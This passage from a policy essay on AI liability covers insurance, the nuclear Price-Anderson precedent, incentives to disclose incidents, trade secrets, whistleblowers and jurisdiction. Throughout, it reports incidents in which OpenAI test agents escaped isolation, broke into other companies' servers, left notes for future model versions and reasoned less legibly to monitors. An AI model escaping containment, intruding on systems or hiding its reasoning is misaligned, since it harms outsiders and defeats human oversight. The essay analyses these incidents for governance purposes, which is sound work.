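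Some insurers are selling cover instead. Munich Re pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. In November, Cowbell announced a policy for small American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) has the details). But the new products are small:

| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that specialist AI insurers sell to one customer | $25–50 million |
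| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Binance theft | $6.3 billion |
| World market for cyber insurance in 2025 | nearly $15 billion |

The last figure is Munich Re's, as cited in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). The Binance theft alone would have used up more than 40% of that amount. A supplier's $50 million policy could have covered less than 1% of Binance's loss.

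Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

At a 0.1% risk, the fair premium for $300 million of cover is $300,000. No frontier developer would change its testing to reduce a premium that small. To affect testing, the law would have to require far more cover than anyone now sells, and a developer that couldn't get it would have to stop work. Insurers would then decide which developers could operate, much as a licensing authority would.

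Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom Allen quotes, expect that fears of AI being uninsurable will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for harms such as a chatbot's bad advice or a faulty estimate, but much less so for a $1 trillion harm, because no amount of experience would give private insurers enough capital to cover it.

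### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, American insurers would not cover the worst accident a nuclear power station might have, and utilities would not build stations without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The act now provides compensation in layers.

- Each large nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell.
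- If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year.
- With about 95 reactors, and a 5% surcharge that the law allows, the total comes to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims but has not committed any particular sum.

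The cover pays even if a supplier made the faulty part, so victims don't have to work out which company was to blame. In a serious accident, operators also give up most of their usual defences.

The cap subsidizes operators, because they do not pay for damages above it. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, which is less than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. Others would bear $84 billion of that. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth $840,000 a year to its operator. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor. Nobody could estimate the equivalent subsidy for AI to within a factor of a hundred.

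The best evidence on whether the insurers made reactors safer concerns inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, regularly sends specialised engineers to the plants and gives operators recommendations. A separate insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Trout describes how one utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then sent the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The blogger aashishreddy suggests that operators supported the institute partly because each would have to help pay for another's accident.

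This is encouraging, but insurance was only one of several pressures on plant owners to be careful. The federal regulator could shut a plant down, and a meltdown would destroy the owner's own reactor, worth billions of dollars. OpenAI lost nothing comparable when its agents broke into other companies' systems. Trout also expects insurance to supplement regulation, not replace it.

Cyber insurance is a less favourable example. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and rarely held customers to their answers. By reimbursing ransoms, they may have helped to finance the criminals. Trout would attribute the difference to competition. An insurer that demands expensive precautions loses customers to one that doesn't, whereas the nuclear insurers pooled their capital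 and their customers could not buy cover elsewhere.

Allen doubts that the nuclear scheme would fit AI, because reactors are few and in known places, while thousands of businesses use the same model. This objection is strong against insuring every use of a model in this way, but weak against insuring frontier developers for harm from their own tests, since there are fewer such developers than reactors. The main problem is that there may be too few developers to cover a very large harm. If six developers each promised to pay $10 billion after an accident, the total would be $60 billion, or 6% of a $1 trillion harm.

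Trout would follow the nuclear model closely for AI catastrophes, making the developer strictly liable up to a cap and protecting everyone else from lawsuits. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make the developer any more careful. Protecting everyone else would be a mistake in a case like Binance's, because the deployer decides what its AI tool can access and should have a reason to decide carefully.

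### Other ways to find the money

A minimum capital rule would be simpler. The law could forbid a company to train or test certain models unless it proved it could pay, say, $200 billion. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions such proof as an alternative to insurance. The rule would raise the expected payment in the opening example from $50 million to $200 million without anyone calculating a premium. But it would exclude all but the richest developers, and no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect them. The same weakness affects a captive insurer, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered one. A captive insurer adds no outside money unless it passes some of the risk on.

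An industry fund spreads the cost among developers. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes one modelled on the schemes that protect savers when a bank fails. It would quickly compensate people whose lawsuits would probably fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm. But if every developer paid the same contribution, careless developers would pay no more than careful ones.

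*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests addressing this with a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. Members would set standards, review one another's incidents and share safety research, because each would lose money if another had an accident. Trout, a co-author, works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a financial interest in the idea, though the nuclear industry's record gives the idea some support. Rivals might use the reviews to learn one another's secrets, or agree to be lenient with everyone.

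Only a government could guarantee most of a $1 trillion loss. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a scheme in which developers must buy private insurance, an industry pool pays for recurring smaller losses, and the federal government reinsures the extreme ones. The government could charge a developer a fee equal to the expected cost to taxpayers. If developers and insurers covered the first $60 billion of a $1 trillion harm, taxpayers would cover the other $940 billion, so a 0.1% chance of that harm would mean a fee of $940 million. A developer that halved the risk would save $470 million.

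The fee works only if officials can tell that the risk has halved. They would need the same tests and inspections as a licensing authority and would face the same lobbying. A flat fee would be easier to collect and would compensate victims just as well, but it would give developers no reason to take more care.

### Cover that makes companies careless

The usual objection to all these schemes is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when somebody else will pay. An uninsured $50 billion company still has $50 billion to lose. If it could insure all of its liability at a fixed price, even that incentive to take care would disappear.

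Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, replies that insured companies should be compared with companies as they behave now. A judgment-proof company already ignores most of the harm it might do, so insurance would reduce its care less than it would reduce the care of a company that could pay for everything. Insurers can also encourage care by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, adjusting the premium to the risk, and carrying out inspections. In the opening example, making the company pay the first $10 billion would preserve a fifth of its original incentive, and a premium that reflected its precautions could more than replace the rest.

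Trout's list of tools includes refusing to pay out when the insured company has broken the policy's terms. In a compulsory scheme, that would hurt the victims. It would be better to require the insurer to pay them and let it recover what it can from the company.

The reply is convincing if the insurer can see what the developer does. If it can't, insurance may make things worse, and the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will sell it anyway.

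### How to find out whether it works

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical test of whether damages deter them, and companies that have just had an accident are a bad sample. If OpenAI isolates its tests better in 2027, the cause may be fear of damages, the California lawsuit, bad publicity or what its engineers learned.

More useful evidence would come from decisions that follow a change in financial exposure. Suppose an insurer offers a developer a $20 million discount for cutting its test environment off from the internet. Internal records could show whether the developer had already planned to do this and whether it would have done so without the discount. If insurers charge careful and careless developers the same premium, the premium gives developers no financial reason to be careful, so researchers have no effect to study. A law that applied only to companies above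 a certain size would also help, because researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it.

Counting reported incidents could mislead insurers, because a developer that installs better monitoring to please its insurer will find more escapes and may look more dangerous than before. Surprise drills would be a fairer measure. An inspector could plant a harmless sign of an escape and record how long the staff took to stop the test.

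There are enough deployers to test whether inspections reduce accidents with a randomized experiment. An insurer with 2,000 small-business customers could choose half of them at random and inspect how much access they give their AI agents. If 5% of the uninspected customers had an accident within a year, and inspections halved that rate, about 50 uninspected customers and 25 inspected ones would have accidents. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

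## Do liability and trade secrecy hide safety evidence?

Insurers, auditors and courts rely on a developer's own records, which the developer knows a victim's lawyer may one day read. Ramakrishnan generally supports negligence suits but thinks one of their worst side effects is that they can leave a company worse off for looking hard for dangers in its models. Unlike a company that never looked, one that finds dangers has records that help a claimant prove what caused the harm. These records also show that the company knew about the danger, which can add punitive damages.

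Suppose a developer notices signs that its agents have harmed outsiders, whose claims would be worth $100 million. If it does not investigate, the victims have a 10% chance of tracing the harm and winning, so it expects to pay $10 million. If it investigates and publishes what it finds, their chance rises to 60% and it expects to pay $60 million, which is $50 million more.

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most dangerous products. Regulators push car and chemical makers to test for dangers and report them, while AI developers face much weaker pressure to do so. Hardly anyone outside the leading AI developers knows enough to find the dangers without those developers' help.

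Strict liability would not solve this problem, and would make it worse in one respect. A developer that hosts its model can log who uses it and for what. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. A developer that must pay for all harm traced to it therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could at least count that choice against the developer.

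Outsiders struggle to tell whether fear of lawsuits has kept a developer quiet. In a letter to Sam Altman, Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access, but the public heard nothing then. Lawyers' caution could explain that silence, but so could embarrassment or a failure to understand what the posts meant. Abolishing lawsuits would also leave other pressures on researchers in place. In Fortune (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on AI risks, and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what they could publish.

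### When ignorance is expensive

Not knowing about a danger is a poor defence if a careful company would have known. In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's top lawyer can tell its executives that good testing offers some protection against a ruinous verdict. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, because the company has to pay whether or not it tested well.

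Legal pressure also extracts information that requests alone do not. Casar (2026) complains that OpenAI, when asked in August how often its models had reached the internet without permission, acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to describe or count it. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, which a single member of Congress cannot, and Alabama's announced one on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November, California had OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control but few details, so the pressure had only partly worked.

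Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident. In the example above, the total award against a silent developer would have to reach $600 million, six times the victims' loss, before staying silent cost as much as disclosing. If the chance of discovery were 1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be 60 times the loss, which American courts would probably strike down. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties can fully correct the incentive to stay ignorant and wants a legal duty to investigate, with independent people checking that developers comply.

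### Cars, hospitals and data breaches

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. A lawsuit by the parents of a young woman who had died in Georgia did much to expose the fault, because their engineer discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing the part number. But the fear of lawsuits had also helped hide it. In a training presentation, GM told staff to avoid dozens of words in writing, including "defect". The company's own investigation found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers disapproved.

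The best numbers on whether honesty invites lawsuits come from medicine. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| Per 100,000 patient encounters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month | 7.03 | 4.52 |
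| New lawsuits a month | 2.13 | 0.75 |

The hospitals settled claims faster, and their liability costs fell by about 59%. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling across Michigan towards the end of the period. The hospitals also employed their own doctors and insured themselves, which made it easier to admit fault.

Michigan's offers of money may have mattered as much as its honesty. Many American states have laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws made non-surgeons more likely to be sued and had no substantial effect for surgeons. A patient who receives an apology without an offer may simply learn that there is a reason to sue.

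That is also the main reason to be careful about applying the Michigan result to AI. Patients usually know who treated them and often know that something went wrong. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, so OpenAI's admission identified a potential defendant.

Cybersecurity is a closer match, and the evidence there supports Ramakrishnan. For a 2023 article, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often run the investigation so they can claim legal privilege over its results. Some lawyers tell investigators not to recommend improvements, or not to write a report at all. One reason is a 2020 ruling that made the bank Capital One hand over an outside firm's report on its breach. The interviews do not measure how common each practice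 is, but they show how a rule meant to give victims more evidence can lead companies to produce less.

### What counts as a trade secret

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's definition is very similar. The owner doesn't have to register the information, and the protection lasts for as long as it remains secret.

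Unpublished model weights easily qualify as trade secrets. A record of failed experiments can also qualify, since a competitor would save money by not repeating them. A developer can therefore argue with some plausibility that its account of how agents escaped from a test is a trade secret, even though other developers need that information.

In court, trade secrecy rarely keeps the evidence from the claimant altogether. The judge usually orders the company to hand it over on condition that only the claimant's lawyers and experts read it. If the case then settles, the documents may stay sealed, and the next victim has to seek the same evidence again.

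Regulators can often obtain secret information but may be unable to pass it on. In 2022 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, persuaded a Californian court to block the release of parts of its permit application, including material on how it analysed crashes. State officials had already read the parts that were withheld from the person who requested the public records. California's SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years.

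Auditors have less power because they usually see only what their contract allows. According to Greenblatt's team, the report noted any redaction by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions about the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence from an assessment in October.

Legislatures can require disclosure despite trade secrecy if they say so in advance. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after the law had made clear that officials could disclose them. A law on AI incidents could likewise specify from the start which of developers' findings will be made public.

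Some of this protection is worth keeping because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and copyright may not protect weights. Trade-secret law gives the owner a claim against the thief. It also gives the owner a reason to guard the weights, since an owner that fails to take reasonable steps to keep them secret loses the right. The law allows criminal prosecution too. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI infrastructure.

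However, auditors can usually test a model on the developer's premises without taking the weights away. A legislature could strictly protect the weights and still require developers to disclose when an agent escaped, what it did and whom it affected.

### Safe harbours and confidential filing

A safe harbour protects a company from a sanction if the company meets a set condition, such as reporting promptly. American pilots have had one for decades. If a pilot breaks a flying rule by mistake and reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

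A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure goes further. Claimants cannot use a company's report to the government as evidence, or obtain drafts that the company wrote only for that report, but they can still obtain the underlying logs and emails. The same distinction makes sense for AI. A developer could tell the government frankly what it thought had gone wrong without giving claimants a report to use as evidence, and claimants could still prove what the agents did.

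Companies could abuse this protection by labelling everything as part of the report. A court would have to decide whether a company would have written a given document anyway, which was the dispute in the Capital One case. A safe harbour should also exclude recklessness. Otherwise, a developer could run a test it knew to be dangerous and gain protection by reporting it promptly.

Confidential filing also protects the company's reputation. Europe's voluntary code for AI developers uses it before anything has gone wrong. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports researchers' concern that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in text that people can read. The article explains that companies that follow the code send the EU's AI Office an assessment of how well people can monitor their models. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets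 in the filings they receive.

But a confidential report does not help a victim who never hears of it. The law should require the developer, or the agency if the developer delays, to notify anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered. The notice can be short and need not admit fault.

### Keeping the evidence

American companies must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were damaging, or even decide the case against the company.

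On 3 August, fifteen states invoked this duty against OpenAI in a letter summarised in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The states also asked the company to stop the tests that led to the attack until it can show that the tests are under control. Forkast reports that the letter warned of sanctions and covered unreleased models, testing procedures and earlier incidents in which models had left notes for future versions.

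OpenAI had already encrypted the main model by then, for a good safety reason, so the outside investigators could not run it. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. An order to preserve evidence should therefore require the developer to keep a model in a form that an authorised investigator can run in isolation.

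The existing duty also starts too late. Nobody at OpenAI expected a lawsuit in late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet, so the company could have deleted the logs of that activity in the ordinary course of business. A fixed retention period, such as the five years the Institute for Law & AI proposes, would prevent such deletion.

The main drawback of requiring developers to preserve records is the loss of privacy. In 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats its users had deleted. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, and the order ended after some months. Records of a developer's own tests contain much less about the public, so the law could cover those first.

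### Whistleblowers under SB 53 and EU law

An employee who reveals a concealed incident makes silence riskier for everyone else in the company. If the chance of discovery in the opening example rose from 10% to 30%, the total award needed to make silence unprofitable would fall from six times the loss to twice the loss.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed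 them anyway.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects more people, including contractors and former staff, and makes the employer prove that a dismissal had a cause other than the worker's report. Workers can go directly to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities do not respond in time, usually within three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent.

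Trade-secret law has matching exceptions. US law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU's exception covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

These rules leave two gaps. First, a dangerous test may not break any law, and SB 53's alternative ground covers only catastrophic risks. Second, none of the rules clearly protects an employee who speaks to a private evaluator such as METR, although an evaluator may understand the problem much better than an official.

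### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack.

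The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told orally, not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang reported that the reason was access to an executive's email, which Wang says the company had granted for recruiting and had not removed when asked. The three also deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Their joint letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

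If OpenAI is right, its staff may still speak freely to evaluators as long as they follow the procedures for confidential material. The remedy would be a written agreement, signed by the evaluator too, that lists what staff may share and whom they should ask when in doubt. If the researchers are right, an audit depends on employees whom the company can dismiss for helping auditors too much, and no written procedure will reassure their colleagues. Auditors would then need a legal right to interview staff in private, and those staff would need the same protection as people who report to the attorney general.

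The public evidence does not show which account is right. The three people may each have broken a different rule, and a company may have good reasons not to publish personnel files. But unless OpenAI gives details, researchers cannot tell what the three did wrong and will probably avoid evaluators altogether. The letter also expresses the fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify limiting METR's access.

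In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document shared with three outside researchers for feedback.

### What victims would give up

Complete immunity for developers that report would remove the fear of lawsuits, but it would leave victims without compensation and weaken the incentive to be careful. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five American states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006. Preventable errors in hospitals gradually became more common there than in states without new caps.

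A better combination would keep the developer's incident report out of court, preserve the underlying evidence and protect whistleblowers. Suppose the first measure lowered victims' chance of winning against a developer that reported the incident from 60% to 30%, while the other two raised their chance against one that hid it from 10% to 30%. With damages of $100 million, the developer would expect to pay $30 million either way, so it would save nothing by hiding the incident.

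Victims of developers that would have come forward anyway would lose $30 million on average, and victims of the others would gain $20 million. With these invented figures, victims as a group would benefit if fewer than 40% of developers would have come forward without the new rules. American law already makes a similar trade-off for air crashes. People who sue after a crash may use the facts that the official investigators collected, but not their conclusion about the cause.

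Waiving fines and punitive damages for developers that report promptly would cost victims less, because they would still receive full compensation. But the waiver conflicts with Weil's scheme for near misses, which relies on punitive damages. A legislature could reduce the conflict by lowering punitive damages for developers that report within days and imposing them in full on those that conceal an incident.

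## Which models, developers and countries do the rules reach?

A duty to report incidents or keep records has no effect if the law does not cover the model involved. Many AI rules take effect only when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Other rules depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, or on where the developer and the victim are.

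### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's AI Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act may therefore cover a developer whose staff in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent. For general-purpose models, however, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. The Next Web notes that, for this reason, the duty to report serious incidents may not have applied to OpenAI's main model.

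Lawyers disagree about whether internal models are outside the Act. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) considers the arguments on both sides. A court could read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a developer's use of a model in its own business. The European Commission's guidelines support this reading, because they list use for internal processes among their examples. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

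Pistillo finds an argument from the Act's preamble more persuasive. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. An internal model usually needs tools and permissions to be of much use, and adding them makes it part of a system. Excluding such models would also be odd, because the Act would then cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most capable model. The same passage exempts purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

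The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly, using EU chemicals law's distinction between small experiments under controlled conditions and product development. A model that researchers train to study deception in a laboratory would probably qualify, but one that helps build the company's next product would not.

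The Act separately excludes testing before a model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion is a bigger problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was testing a prototype. Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment are arguably outside the Act. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' servers. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, so a court would have to decide whether an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

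The incident may still fall under the Act because a released model was involved. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, while the incident was under way. LawAI points out that a model can trigger the reporting duty even if it contributes only indirectly to a serious incident. If Sol triggered the duty, the report would have to cover every model that played a significant role, including the prototype. Some lawyers add that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement is delayed until launch.

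This is a weak basis for a reporting duty, because Sol played only a small part in the attack. If OpenAI had run the test with the prototype alone, the agents could have done much the same damage, and the company would have had a good argument for reporting nothing. LawAI would extend the duty to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, but is unsure that the current text allows this.

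California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. Large frontier developers must assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models, and send a summary of those assessments to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, every quarter. LawAI objects that a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chose to carry out, so less thorough assessment leaves it with less to report. It proposes fuller quarterly reports, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported. The update would be more useful than the quarterly report in a case like OpenAI's, where staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May but a summary for April to June would have arrived at the end of June at the earliest.

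Negligence law does not require a release at all, so OpenAI's plans for the prototype would hardly matter to a claim by Hugging Face.

### Counting training operations

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. Such models fall under the AI Act's strictest duties for models. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

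A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which a model learns. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and small companies can be confident that the rules do not apply to them. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that takes 5 × 10^25. SB 53 would not cover the later model, although it would be just as dangerous. LawAI expects models below the limit to overtake today's best in the near future. It also says public data do not show whether the main model in the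 Hugging Face attack was above or below 10^26. If it was below, SB 53 would not have required a report about that model even if its escape had killed somebody.

Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is a poor measure of the risk from agents, and would judge that risk by how independently an agent works, what tools it has and where people use it. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The Binance theft also supports their argument, since the exchange's AI tool was dangerous because of what it could access, regardless of how much computing power its developer had used.

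LawAI would attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models (the general-purpose models on which it builds its products), including internal models and models still in training. Nobody would then need to know how many operations OpenAI used to train its prototype. But a company would still become a frontier developer only by training at least one model above the limit, so the law would not cover a company that made only smaller, efficient models.

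Test results would be a more accurate threshold, but only if developers had to run the tests. The law could use computing power or research spending to decide which companies must test their models, and then use the results to decide what else those companies must do.

### When anyone can run the model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a start-up retrains the model to refuse fewer requests, and a clinic uses the retrained model as an agent. If the agent breaks into another company's database, the developer will blame the start-up for removing the safeguards, and the start-up will blame the clinic for giving the agent too much freedom.

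Under the Commission's guidelines, the start-up takes on a model developer's duties only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of this, so the most worrying modifications would usually not trigger those duties. The start-up could still be liable for negligence, which has no computing threshold.

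European law also has exemptions for open publication. The AI Act relieves developers of freely licensed open models of some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As Pistillo notes, its preamble excludes most non-profit suppliers but includes software that people pay for with money or, in most cases, personal data. If a manufacturer builds a non-profit's free model into a household robot and the model is defective, an injured customer can sue the manufacturer but not the non-profit. It is less clear whether the directive covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, though a court could well regard that as commercial.

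Matias and Zhang point out that the developer of an open-weight model may never see the incidents the model is involved in, so they would extend incident reporting to everyone in the supply chain. In the example, the clinic would have to report the break-in because it has the agent's records. Such a rule would not help when a criminal runs the model at home.

Hosting companies can take down their copies of a released model, but nobody can recall the rest, so the remaining remedy is mostly damages. A victim would have to argue that the release itself was careless, for example because the developer never checked what the model could do without its safeguards. The developer would reply that somebody else removed the safeguards, but that defence is weak if the developer knew how easily people could remove them. If a criminal launched a worm like the one in the Toronto experiment, it could run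 on its victims' own computers, so the developer would have no account to suspend.

### Developers and victims in different countries

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place a model on the EU market, and to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a developer that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. An agent that escapes from a test in California and breaks into a server in Paris does not fit either description well, partly because nobody in Paris is using its output in any ordinary sense.

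A victim outside the United States can often sue in its own country, where the court will usually apply the law of the place where the damage occurred. California, like most American states, will generally enforce a foreign court's final award of damages if that court had jurisdiction and the procedure was fair, but the same law does not cover foreign fines. An Australian company injured by an American developer's AI agent could therefore collect its damages in California. The European Commission would have to collect a fine from whatever the developer owned or earned in Europe, and a developer with no business there could probably ignore it.

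American judgments are also hard to enforce abroad. Courts in Germany and Japan have refused to enforce American awards of punitive damages, so the damages Weil proposes for near misses would be hard to collect from a developer whose assets were there. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced only a few American ones. In the Binance case, American authorities have seized some of the stolen coins but have not reached the thieves.

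A government can act much faster against a developer in its own territory. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Claude Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock calls this in effect a licensing regime, which officials improvised from powers that Congress had not designed for AI, without giving the company a chance to contest the decision first.

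Governments can also help one another by sharing incident reports. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European regulators exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee confidentiality. SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes no foreign regulators, and LawAI thinks that even sharing with other US states is only arguably allowed. California may therefore be able to receive reports from Brussels more easily than it can send them, which is unfortunate because most of the leading American developers are in California. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, which would at least let officials compare the reports they do receive.

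### Washington and the states

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to pre-empt state AI laws. None had become a statute by 29 November 2026.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state AI laws |
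|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Creates a task force to challenge them in court and withholds some broadband money from states whose laws are "onerous" |
| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Would override laws on model development for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Argues that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation |
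| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law without Congress. No court had settled the question by late November. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any judge had ruled on suits against the original law by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. By June, other states were increasingly passing the kind of rules that the president had warned them against, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

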